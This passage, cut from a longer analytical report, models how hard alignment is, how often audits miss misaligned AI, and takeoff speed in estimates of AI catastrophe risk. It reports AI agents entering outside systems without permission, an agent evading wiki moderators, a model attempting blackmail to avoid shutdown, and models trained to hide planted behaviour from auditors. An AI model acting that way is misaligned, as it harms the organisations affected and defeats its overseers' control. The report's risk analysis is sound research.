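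A Monte Carlo analysis has to include this in its sampling. Drawing one value of u per run and using it for all five systems gives the 67%. Drawing a new value for each system gives 75%, because it treats the systems' tests as unrelated. If the systems were also close copies, so that all or none were misaligned, and one override decision covered them all, they would behave like a single system. The chance of a misaligned deployment would then fall to 24% at u = 0.5 and 11% at u = 0.1, and the ratio would return to 2.1.

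## Allowing for a link with alignment difficulty

A Monte Carlo analysis that draws m and u independently assumes that tests work equally well however hard alignment is. But if alignment is hard, developers will build more misaligned systems, and their tests may also miss a larger share of them. The total is then higher than it would be if calculated from the average values of m and u.

### The covariance identity

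For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + Cov(x, y)

E[x] is the average of x over all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Cov(x, y), the covariance, is the average of (x − E[x]) × (y − E[y]). It is positive if x and y tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent.

The formula for P multiplies m by u, so the identity applies to it. If k, h and r stay fixed,

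average total = total at the average inputs + h(1 − k) × Cov(m, u)

In the running example, h(1 − k) is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The table uses invented values for three equally likely worlds that differ in alignment difficulty. It gives the total risk twice, once with u rising as alignment gets harder and once with the order of u reversed.

| World | m | u rising | Total | u falling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
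| Easy | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.45% | 0.8 | 3.05% |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.5 | 7.25% | 0.5 | 7.25% |
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.8 | 18.8% | 0.2 | 9.2% |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 9.5% | 0.5 | 6.5% |

Both versions have the running example's averages, 0.4 for m and 0.5 for u, which multiply to 0.2. When u rises with difficulty, however, the average of the three products is

(0.01 + 0.175 + 0.64) / 3 = 0.275

The covariance is therefore 0.075, which adds 0.2 × 0.075, or 1.5 percentage points, to the running example's 8%. If u instead falls as difficulty rises, the average product is 0.125, the covariance is −0.075, and the total drops by 1.5 percentage points.

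The link can add at most about 1.5 points for values spread this widely, because m and u already rise almost in step. With a correlation of 0.5, it would add about 0.75 points. Moving u from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the total by 6.4 points, so in this example the level of u matters more than its link with difficulty.

### A correctly elicited u already contains the link

The undetected-deployment factor is conditional on the system being misaligned, and most misaligned systems come from the hard world. The right value for the three worlds is therefore an average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 that gives the hard world the most weight, rather than a plain average.

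Suppose developers build 1,000 candidate systems in each world, and u rises with alignment difficulty. Of these, 50 are misaligned in the easy world, 350 in the middle one and 800 in the hard one, for a total of 1,200. Developers deploy 10, 175 and 640 of the misaligned systems without detecting the misalignment, for a total of 825. The probability that they miss a misaligned system is therefore 825 / 1,200, or 0.69. Using this value in the original formula gives 9.5% with no correction for covariance.

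The error comes from treating 0.5, the average across worlds, as the conditional probability. The opposite error is to start with 0.69 and then add the covariance, which counts the link twice and gives 11%. If a forecaster's considered answer to the conditional question is 0.5, the running example's 8% needs no adjustment, however strongly m and u are correlated.

A forecaster who is asked the right question can still easily get the answer wrong. Learning that a system is misaligned is evidence that alignment is hard, and in this example it raises the probability of the hard world from one third to two thirds. A forecaster who supposes the system is misaligned but keeps the three worlds equally likely will still answer 0.5. Carlsmith's observation that people struggle to imagine earlier premises having come true applies here too. One check is to ask the forecaster for m and u in each world,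 calculate the conditional probability from them, and compare it with the direct answer. If the two differ, the forecaster should revise one of them.

Benchmark averages can introduce the same error. AuditBench's easiest and hardest groups of models have miss rates of 48.7% and 77.8%, which average 63% when the groups are weighted equally. If four out of five real misaligned systems resembled the hardest group and the rest resembled the easiest, the right average would be 72%.

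A Monte Carlo simulation needs different inputs, because each run represents one possible world. The value of u in each run should be the probability of a miss in that world, and the simulation has to sample u and m together. Sampling them separately would break the link between them, as mixing answers from different respondents did in the survey of 42 forum readers.

### The dispute over layers of protection

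Philosophers have argued about the same problem in a four-stage model. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful systems appear, their goals could keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable the ones that would (oversight).

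Each is a layer of protection, and destruction requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of the four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed. If each of these is 50%, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. Alignment failure resembles m. Oversight failure is broader than u, because oversight can also fail when people detect misalignment but are unwilling to act on it or unable to stop a system already in use.

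Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to each layer as "structurally independent" of the others. They later grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would also be harder to control.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, accepts the formula but thinks 50% is too low for the last failure. People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. He splits oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats them as equally likely. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so the chance of successful oversight falls from 50% to 25%:

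0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Grossi calls the rise from 6.25% to 9.4% an increase of roughly 33%, but it is about 50%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI and so is also unavailable once a ban has failed. Only one of the three kinds is then still available, and the total rises to 10.4%.

Grossi's argument is a good reason to reconsider the 50%, but it doesn't show that the formula is missing a term. A forecaster who had already allowed for the loss of AI overseers and still thought oversight had an even chance would be right to keep 6.25%. The size of Grossi's correction also depends on how he divides the methods of oversight. With four equally likely kinds, only one of which needs aligned AI, the same reasoning gives 7.8%. He acknowledges that the principle behind these equal weights is controversial.

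Uncertainty shared by all four layers can have a much larger effect. Cappelen and colleagues calculate a risk of 66% for a pessimist, who gives each layer a 10% chance of success, and 0.01% for a strong optimist, who gives each 90%. Someone who thinks these two views are equally likely has an average success probability of 50% for each layer but an average risk of 33%, more than five times the 6.25% risk from four independent layers that each have a 50% chance of success.

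Grossi also describes a link that a correlation between failures doesn't capture well. Suppose an accident leads governments to restrict AI research, but a powerful system appears anyway, mostly through AI improving itself. The restrictions would then have weakened oversight, because researchers would know less about how to control the system than if their work had continued.

Other criticism suggests that the model overestimates the risk. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Leonard Dung argues that the four layers leave out other ways to survive, such as a world with many powerful AI systems, in which the aligned ones restrain the misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the overestimate is very large. Grossi thinks an extra layer for unknown ways to survive would be impossible to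 calibrate. Setting it at 50% would halve the total to about 3.1%, but if it contained four separate ways, each with a 50% chance, the total would be 0.4%. It would also be impossible to say how the unknown ways were linked to the known ones.

### Why misses might rise with difficulty

Developers who don't understand a system well enough to give it the right aims may also understand it too poorly to notice that its aims are wrong. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines a related problem, that different alignment methods may fail together. With ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

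In a comparison of seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail, the cheap methods that fit easily into current practice, such as training on human ratings or on ratings by another AI, share almost all of their failure conditions. Two of these conditions would also weaken tests. A system that pretends to be aligned during training could do the same during an audit. And if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, human raters will reward bad answers and human auditors will pass them.

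The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. It excludes safety evaluations, which they regard as promising extra protection because such evaluations differ so much from training methods. Failures of training and of safety evaluations may therefore be less closely linked than failures of two similar training methods.

Grossi's point about AI overseers gives another reason to expect a positive link. If developers use one AI to audit another and train both in the same way, a failure of that training could produce both a misaligned system and an unreliable auditor.

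Repeated retraining can create a link even if the test is equally good in every world. Suppose a test misses 10% of misaligned versions of a system and never flags an aligned one. After each flag, the developer trains a fresh version, which is misaligned with probability m, and continues until a version passes. The probability that the released version is misaligned is

0.1m / (0.1m + 1 − m)

| World | m for each version | Probability that the released version is misaligned | u for the whole project |
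|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.35 | 5.1% | 0.15 |
| Hard | 0.8 | 28.6% | 0.36 |

The last column treats the whole project as one system and gives the probability that a project whose first version is misaligned ends up releasing a misaligned version that passed the test. After a misaligned version is caught, the next one is usually aligned in the easy world but usually misaligned again in the hard world, where each new attempt is another chance for a misaligned version to pass.

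Selection also changes which flaws remain. Suppose 80 of 100 misaligned systems have visible flaws and 20 have hidden flaws, and a test catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The test catches 74 systems, and 18 of the 26 that pass have hidden flaws. A second test with the same strengths and weaknesses would catch only about nine of those 26, or 35%, compared with 74% of the original 100.

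Retraining a model on a test's findings may turn a visible flaw into a hidden one. Sheshadri and colleagues did something close to this deliberately when they trained AuditBench's models not to confess their planted behaviour. They used an automated process to find prompts that drew out confessions, had an AI rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. The models then confessed much less often, but they all still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model. A developer who penalised every worrying answer in a test could get the same result by accident. Dung and Mai raise a similar concern about methods that inspect a model's internal workings, because also using those methods in training could make the model better at deceiving.

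Training against confession did not always make the models much harder to audit. In models that had learned the behaviour from documents, the best tool identified it in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against confession and in 82.6% after the stronger training.

AuditBench's results show that a developer's training methods can change the miss rate while the flaw stays the same. They don't show that m and u rise together, because the researchers planted a flaw in every model and chose how to hide it.

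### Why misses might fall with difficulty

If alignment is very hard, early, less capable systems may misbehave in obvious ways. Developers would then test later systems more thoroughly and be more suspicious when the tests find no problems. If alignment is usually easy, developers may become complacent and miss the rare misaligned system.

AuditBench supports part of this argument. Some planted behaviours, including flattery and self-promotion, appeared in the models' ordinary answers. The auditing agent reliably identified these behaviours through conversation alone, even though the models rarely admitted to them. Auditors have many chances to notice a flaw that affects much of what a system does.

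Cappelen and colleagues list recent failures in leading models in their reply to a critic who defended the prospects for alignment. In one test, a model planned to replace a competing model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) with its own. In another, Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. Cappelen and colleagues offer these cases as evidence that alignment is difficult. Researchers caught the misbehaviour in every case, so the list is also evidence that tests can work. But we can't infer from it that u is low, because it leaves out any failures that went undetected.

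Early failures lower u only if developers respond by fixing the cause or improving their tests. If developers just retrain until the misbehaviour stops appearing, they start the selection process that raises u. A positive link therefore seems more likely than a negative one, particularly for systems capable of hiding their aims. The evidence is too thin to tell how strong the link is, so an analyst could use a moderate positive correlation as the main case and a negative one as a check.

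As difficulty increases, u might also rise and then fall. Suppose u is 0.3 in the easy world, 0.8 in the middle one, where flaws are common but subtle, and 0.4 in the hard one, where they are blatant. The average is still 0.5, and u clearly depends on difficulty, but the covariance is only 0.005 and the total is 8.1%.

### Representing the link in a model

The table of three worlds is a scenario table, the simplest way to include dependence. The analyst describes a few worlds, gives each a probability, chooses values for all the inputs within each world, and averages the totals. Changing the probabilities to 50% for the easy world, 30% for the middle one and 20% for the hard one lowers the total from 9.5% to 7.2%.

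A scenario table can also link more than two inputs. A misaligned system might do more harm in the hard world, for example because its aims are further from what its developers intended. If h is 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 in the three worlds, its average is still 0.25, but the total rises from 9.5% to 12.8%. The covariance of m and u alone would not account for this increase.

A Bayesian network represents the same links as a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values its direct causes can take. Here, arrows would run from alignment difficulty to whether the system is misaligned, from both of these to whether the tests flag it, and from the test result to deployment. Touzet and colleagues, whose review covers Bayesian networks and copulas, argue that quantitative estimates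 should build on the causal links between the steps of a scenario.

The network also lets an analyst reason backwards from evidence. Suppose a test flags 10% of aligned systems in every world, but its miss rate rises from 20% to 80% as alignment gets harder. A pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 40% to only 34%, compared with 27% for a test that misses half of misaligned systems in every world. If a system passes and later turns out to be misaligned, the probability of the hard world rises from 33% to 78%, and the estimated total for the next candidate system rises from 9.5% to about 16%.

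Copulas are useful when the inputs have continuous distributions instead of a few possible values. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen dependence, leaving each distribution unchanged. With the common Gaussian copula, a simulation could draw m and u as follows:

1. Draw two independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose they are 1.0 and 0.2.
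2. Keep the 1.0 for m. For a correlation of 0.5, calculate the number for u as (0.5 × 1.0) + (√0.75 × 0.2) = 0.67.
3. Convert both numbers to percentiles of the bell curve, which are 84% and 75%.
4. Read off the values at those percentiles. With m uniform between 0.1 and 0.7 and u uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, they are m = 0.60 and u = 0.70.

Repeating this many times, with the other inputs still drawn independently, gives an average total of about 8.4%, compared with 8% when m and u are independent. If m and u always rise together, the average is 8.8%. The effect is smaller than in the three worlds because this distribution for m is less spread out.

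Different copulas can produce the same covariance but differ in how often m and u are both extremely high. If the other inputs are independent, the average total would be the same, but the chance that the total exceeds a limit such as 10% could differ. An analyst who cares about such a limit should try more than one copula.

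## Allowing for a link with takeoff speed

Takeoff speed can link u to h, just as alignment difficulty can link m to u. In a fast takeoff, developers have less time to test each system before deployment, so they miss more misaligned systems. They also have less time to notice and fix problems after deployment, so each misaligned system they miss is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose each month of testing catches 35% of the misaligned systems that earlier months missed. Testing then misses 65% of misaligned systems after one month, 42% after two and 27% after three. If competition cuts the testing period from three months to one, and the developer deploys the system when testing ends, the share missed more than doubles. Extra months help less if the system recognises the tests.

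The effect on h depends on whether people can notice the problem and stop the system before it gains so much influence that nobody can stop it. If noticing and stopping take three months, people would stop a system that needed a year to gain that influence, but not one that needed six weeks. A fast takeoff shortens the time the system needs, and it may not make people any quicker.

### Two equally likely speeds

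The table uses invented values for a slow world and a fast world. The other inputs keep their values from the running example.

| World | u | h | Total | Risk removed by lowering u by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.35 | 0.1 | 3.9% | 0.32 points |
| Fast | 0.65 | 0.4 | 13.5% | 1.28 points |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.7% | 0.80 points |

The averages of u and h are the same as in the running example, but the total rises from 8% to 8.7% because u and h are high together. Their covariance is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the formula multiplies it by m(1 − k), or 0.32, which adds 0.72 percentage points to the total.

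Because h is four times as high in the fast world, a given cut in u lowers the average total four times as much there. This matters for tests that take a long time. A test that needs six months might lower u only in the slow world, where a cut of 0.1 takes 0.16 points off the average total. The same cut in the fast world alone would take off 0.64 points.

As with difficulty, the right conditional value, here of h, already includes the link. Of 1,000 misaligned systems in each world, developers deploy 480 in the slow one and 720 in the fast one, counting overrides. The fast world therefore accounts for 60% of these deployments, and the right h is

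(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.28

Putting 0.28 into the original formula with u = 0.5 gives 8.7% with no further correction.

### Combining speed with difficulty

The next table varies both difficulty and takeoff speed. It uses the three equally likely difficulty worlds, in which m and u rise together, and lowers u by 0.15 if takeoff is slow or raises it by 0.15 if takeoff is fast. Each cell gives u, then the total.

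| Difficulty | m | Slow takeoff (h = 0.1) | Fast takeoff (h = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.05, 2.1% | 0.35, 3.0% |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.35, 3.7% | 0.65, 12.1% |
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.65, 7.8% | 0.95, 32.7% |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.35, 4.5% | 0.65, 15.9% |

If all six combinations are equally likely, the average total is 10.2%. The link with difficulty adds 1.5 points to the running example's 8%, and the link with speed adds another 0.7. The combination of hard alignment and a fast takeoff has a one-in-six chance but accounts for more than half of the average risk.

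This calculation assumes that a fast takeoff is equally likely however hard alignment is. That may be wrong, because a fast takeoff also gives researchers less time to learn how to build aligned systems, and a problem they could have solved in ten years may be too hard to solve in one. Suppose the chances of the easy, middle and hard cases are one sixth, one third and one half if takeoff is fast, and one half, one third and one sixth if it is slow. The averages of m, u and h don't change, but the total rises from 10.2% to 12.2%.

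### A race between alignment and catastrophe

The health economist who surveyed 42 forum readers wrote a second essay for the same contest, on the value of extra time. Carlsmith's model doesn't track when each step happens, and the economist argued that the order of events matters. If researchers solve alignment completely in 2050, a catastrophe that misaligned AI would have caused in 2055 never happens.

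The economist therefore rebuilt the model as a race between three outcomes: an out-of-control AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or a lasting totalitarian government. The simulation kept the probability of each step fixed at the survey's mean, drew the dates at random from the respondents' answers, and recorded which outcome came first in each of thousands of runs. Accounting for timing cut the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

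The fall came from the spread in the dates. The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, alignment is always solved a few years too late. But about 20% of the respondents expected alignment to come first, and a model that draws dates at random includes some of those cases.

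A smaller invented example works the same way. Suppose a catastrophe is due in 2040, 2055 or 2070, and alignment is solved in 2045, 2060 or 2075. Each date is equally likely, and the two dates are independent. Alignment comes first in three of the nine possible pairs, so it prevents a third of the catastrophes. Using only the middle dates would put alignment five years late every time and suggest that it prevents none.

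Part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% comes from simulated races in which nuclear war or totalitarian rule happens before an AI catastrophe can, so that part doesn't mean humanity is safer. The economist also warned that the model treats alignment as a single breakthrough limited only by time, when money or expertise might be the real constraint. The model leaves out how governments might speed up or slow down the research.

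In the economist's results, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe. Including dates made less difference when a possible catastrophe was closer, because alignment had little chance of being solved first. In the report's formula, the effect of speed would appear mainly as a lower m in the slow world.

The economist also tried a version that included detection, in which humanity could escape the danger either by solving alignment or by developing a test that shows whether a system is aligned before anyone exposes it to high-risk situations. This moved a significant share of the probability from catastrophe to safety. The economist presented the result as exploratory. The result also assumes that the test is reliable, which is much more than any published audit has achieved.

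### How long discovery took in 2026

The benefit of a slow takeoff depends on how quickly people notice problems. In 2026, several developers found that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, and the dates show how long some of these intrusions went unnoticed.

In one case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents the government later released. Its dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June, although some accounts give 18 June.

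| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

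OpenAI knew about the breach for more than a third of the 88 days before the portal went offline. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

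Anthropic took longer to discover its own cases. The earliest intrusions date from April, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and it published them on 30 July.

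At least 84 days therefore passed between the earliest intrusions and the start of the search, which took about a day. The evidence was in the records all along. If the same is true of future systems, monitoring the records continuously could greatly shorten the delay without any advance in detecting misalignment. Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner and that it will expand its monitoring.

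The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not detected the intrusions. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* describes a later set of cases, which India's cyber security agency reported on 15 October. AI companies had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and evaluation, and none of those organisations had detected the access. The article doesn't give the dates of the intrusions, so the delay is unknown.

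Automatic defences sometimes worked much faster. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after roughly an hour, but that was long enough for 15 real systems to download and run the package, and for Claude to use one company's stolen credentials to go further into its infrastructure.

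The known delays are probably shorter than the typical one, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times, so it may still discover intrusions that are almost a year old.

None of these incidents is a case of catastrophic misalignment. Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the Australian intrusions happened during internal training and evaluation, before any deployment in the sense used here. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate u or h, but they are evidence of how long developers take to notice harmful actions in their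 own records, which affects h. A system that was trying to hide its actions could take longer to catch.

Whether 54 days is a long time depends on the speed of progress. If the capability of the leading systems, however measured, doubled every year, it would grow by about 11% in that time. If it doubled every month, it would be about three and a half times as high by the time the developer found the first sign of trouble.

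### When slow progress gives less protection

The two-speed example assumes that a slow takeoff lowers risk, but more time also allows more deployments. In the slow world, one candidate system adds 1.9 percentage points of risk, compared with 11.5 points in the fast world. If developers in the slow world build seven systems one after another, with independent outcomes, the risk from misaligned deployment reaches 12.7%, which is more than a single system adds in the fast world.

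People may also come to depend on AI during a slow takeoff. A hospital or bank that has used a system for years may be unable to switch it off without serious disruption, even after someone shows that it is misaligned. Managers would then override more findings and correct fewer failures. If k rose to 0.5 and h to 0.2 in the slow world, that world's total would rise from 3.9% to 7.4%.

Early warnings help only if people respond to them, for example by stopping training that reinforces unwanted behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

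In another case, OpenAI's agents posted pages on a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that after the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The moderators had noticed the activity but couldn't stop the agents themselves. The activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers who studied the case took this as a sign that employees had stepped in.

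Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials knew about the incident for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI later said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Without one, other developers may not learn from a warning in time to check their own systems. Anthropic checked its systems in July, once OpenAI had disclosed the breach.

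In the formula, a slow takeoff loses much of its benefit if people ignore warnings. If they responded so badly that h stayed at 0.4, the total in the slow world would be 9.7% instead of 3.9%. The slow world would still be somewhat safer than the fast one, because developers would have more time to test before deployment.

### How likely is a fast takeoff?

The even odds in the two-speed example are invented, and the evidence from 2026 can be read in more than one way. Some of it suggests rapid progress, at least in hacking. When Anthropic began testing its models' cyber skills in February 2025, it used 40 exercises. By mid-2026, it was also using benchmarks that measure whether a model can find previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI's models had by then used such a vulnerability to break out of a test environment. India's cyber security agency also found criminals using AI agents in attacks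 that took effect within a few hours, compared with a few days for earlier attacks.

Other evidence suggests that the systems are applying familiar skills faster and more widely. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the breaches there were "not super sophisticated". Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic flaws. Aryan reports that the agents in the Indian cases also exploited basic flaws, such as passwords and keys left in public code. The agency said AI did this faster and on a larger scale than human attackers.

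More capable models might also behave better. Of the three Anthropic models involved, the oldest continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. If this pattern held, rapid progress would raise risk less than the two-speed example assumes. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish the pattern, and its newest model had already compromised a real company before it stopped.

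All of this evidence is about hacking, and about systems that exist now. Takeoff speed concerns later systems, so fast progress today doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, and slow progress wouldn't rule one out. An analyst can leave the probability of the fast world open and call it w. The average total in the two-speed example is then

3.9% + (w × 9.6 percentage points)

Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance gets a total of 5.8%, and someone who gives it 80% gets 11.6%. With a legal limit of 10%, they would disagree about whether to allow the deployment even if they agreed on how well the tests work at each speed. The total reaches the limit when w, the chance of a fast takeoff, is about 63%.

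## Deciding which evaluation research reduces risk most

Evaluation research can lower u by giving developers better tests, or measure u by finding out how often existing tests fail. Better tests reduce risk only if somebody holds back a system they would otherwise have deployed, and measurements only if somebody then replaces a bad test or stops relying on it.

### When a test result changes the decision

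Suppose a developer must either deploy a candidate system or shelve it. Deploying has a benefit of 1, shelving is worth 0, and a catastrophe causes a loss of L, measured in multiples of that benefit. With the running example's m = 0.4 and h = 0.25, an untested system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Deploying it is worth 1 − 0.1L on average, so the developer should deploy it if L is below 10 and shelve it if L is above 10.

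If a test with a miss rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 flags a system, the probability of misalignment rises to 77% and the chance of catastrophe to 19.2% (0.77 × 0.25). Deploying the system is still worthwhile if L is below 5.2 (1/0.192). If the system passes, the probability of misalignment falls to 27% and the chance of catastrophe to 6.8%, so deploying is worthwhile if L is below 14.8.

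The test therefore changes the decision only if L is between about 5.2 and 14.8. The developer deploys even flagged systems if L is below that range, and shelves even those that pass if L is above it.

With a miss rate of 0.1, the band runs from about 4.7 to 58. The upper bound rises sharply because a pass is now much stronger evidence of alignment. The lower bound hardly changes, and no test could push it below 4, because even a system known to be misaligned has only a one-in-four chance of causing a catastrophe. By this arithmetic, such a system is still worth deploying when L is less than 4.

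The value of a test is the developer's average payoff with the test minus the payoff without it. At L = 10, the payoff without a test is zero. With the weaker test, the developer deploys the 74% of systems that pass and accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe, for a payoff of 0.74 − (0.05 × 10) = 0.24.

| L | Best choice without a test | Value of test with miss rate 0.5 | Value of test with miss rate 0.1 | Value of a perfect test |
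|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Deploy | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 8 | Deploy | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 | Either | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 12 | Shelve | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 20 | Shelve | 0 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 50 | Shelve | 0 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 100 | Shelve | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

A test can be valuable and still raise the risk of catastrophe. At L = 8, a developer without a test would deploy, so the weaker test lowers the risk from 10% to 5%. At L = 12, a developer without a test would shelve the system, so the same test raises the risk from zero to 5%. The test is worth 0.14 in both cases, but at L = 12 the gain comes from deploying systems that would otherwise have been shelved.

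### Whose loss counts

The losses in question are probably far above these bands. Carlsmith's fourth premise involves more than a trillion dollars of damage. If a deployment is worth $10 billion, a trillion-dollar loss gives L = 100, and human extinction would be much worse. At L = 100, with the other values unchanged, society should rely on a pass only if the miss rate is below 5.6%. An evaluator could show this with 95% confidence by catching all of 52 planted flaws. At L = 1,000, the miss rate would have to be below 0.54%, and showing that would take about 550 catches without a miss.

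A developer doesn't bear the whole loss, because it can't lose more than it owns. It may therefore act as if L were 4 even when the loss to everyone is 1,000 times the benefit. It would then deploy flagged systems, and a better test would change nothing. An override rate of 0.2 could mean that one developer in five is in this position.

Kaur's rule for acting on a result gives the same bounds if the net harm from deploying a misaligned system is hL − 1. Both calculations assume that the decision-maker knows m, h and the test's error rates, but nobody knows these for future systems. The two-choice model also treats the test as free. If the weaker test cost 0.1 to run, the band in which it was worth running would shrink to between 7.2 and 12.8.

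Real developers also have more than two choices. They can repair a flagged system and test it again, which makes a flag more useful and lowers the bottom of the band. Shelving a system may have negative value if a careless competitor then deploys a more dangerous one. The bands therefore help show when a test matters, but a regulator couldn't adopt them as thresholds.

### What it is worth to measure a miss rate

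Suppose a regulator with L = 20 must decide whether to allow systems that pass a test. The test's false-alarm rate is 0.1, but the regulator thinks its miss rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The average miss rate is 0.3, and at that rate a pass is good enough for any L up to 22. The regulator therefore allows the systems that pass, and the chance of catastrophe is 3%.

A study then reveals the true miss rate. If it is 0.1, the regulator continues to allow systems that pass, with a 1% risk. If it is 0.5, a pass is no longer good enough, and the regulator allows no systems. The average risk falls from 3% to 0.5%, although the test itself has not improved. The average payoff rises from 0.06 to 0.19, so the study is worth 0.13.

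The regulator would rely on the test at either miss rate if L = 8 and at neither if L = 100, so the study would be worth nothing in both cases. If L = 30, the regulator would forbid all deployment without the study but allow some systems after a good result. The study would then raise the average risk from zero to 0.5% in exchange for the benefits of deployment.

The decision also determines how large a study needs to be. To tell a miss rate of 0.1 from one of 0.5, an evaluator could plant flaws in ten independent models and conclude that the test has the lower miss rate if it catches eight or more. This rule would misjudge the better test 7% of the time and the worse one 5%. Ten cases could be enough for the regulator with L = 20, while one with L = 1,000 would need hundreds. Both would still have to judge whether planted flaws resemble real ones.

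### Comparing marginal gains

Measurement changes decisions about existing tests. For research that improves the tests themselves, the formula directly gives the reduction in risk. In the running example, cutting u by 0.1 lowers the total risk by 0.8 percentage points, from 8.0% to 7.2%, while cutting the override rate k by 0.1 lowers it by 0.5 points.

Making both cuts saves 1.4 points, slightly more than the two separate savings combined. Better detection gives developers more findings to act on, and a lower override rate means they act on more of them. The table shows how the two savings change with k when u is 0.5.

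| Override rate k | Saved by cutting u by 0.1 | Saved by cutting k by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.8 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 points |

A small cut to whichever of u and k is larger reduces risk more than an equal cut to the other. An analyst who thinks that tests already catch most misaligned systems but that developers usually ignore the findings should therefore prioritize binding rules over better tests.

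The gain from lowering u also depends on how hard alignment is and how fast takeoff is. Across the three worlds used earlier for alignment difficulty, cutting u by 0.1 reduces risk by 1.6 points in the hardest and 0.1 points in the easiest, a 16-fold difference. The gain is also four times as large in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, so it is 64 times as large in the hardest world with a fast takeoff as in the easiest world with a slow one.

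A funder should therefore ask which cases a new test would work on. A method that lowers the average miss rate only by catching more easy cases could reduce total risk very little. AuditBench's results on its hardest models, where the tools barely helped, are a better guide here than its overall averages.

### Applying this to research options

The earlier breakdown of u into three inputs helps compare projects. In its central case, developers test 95% of misaligned systems in time (t), 10% of those pass because they recognise the tests (a), and decision-makers never learn about 40% of the rest (s). This gives u of about 0.49 and a total of 7.9%. The changes in the table are invented.

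| Type of work | Change | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|
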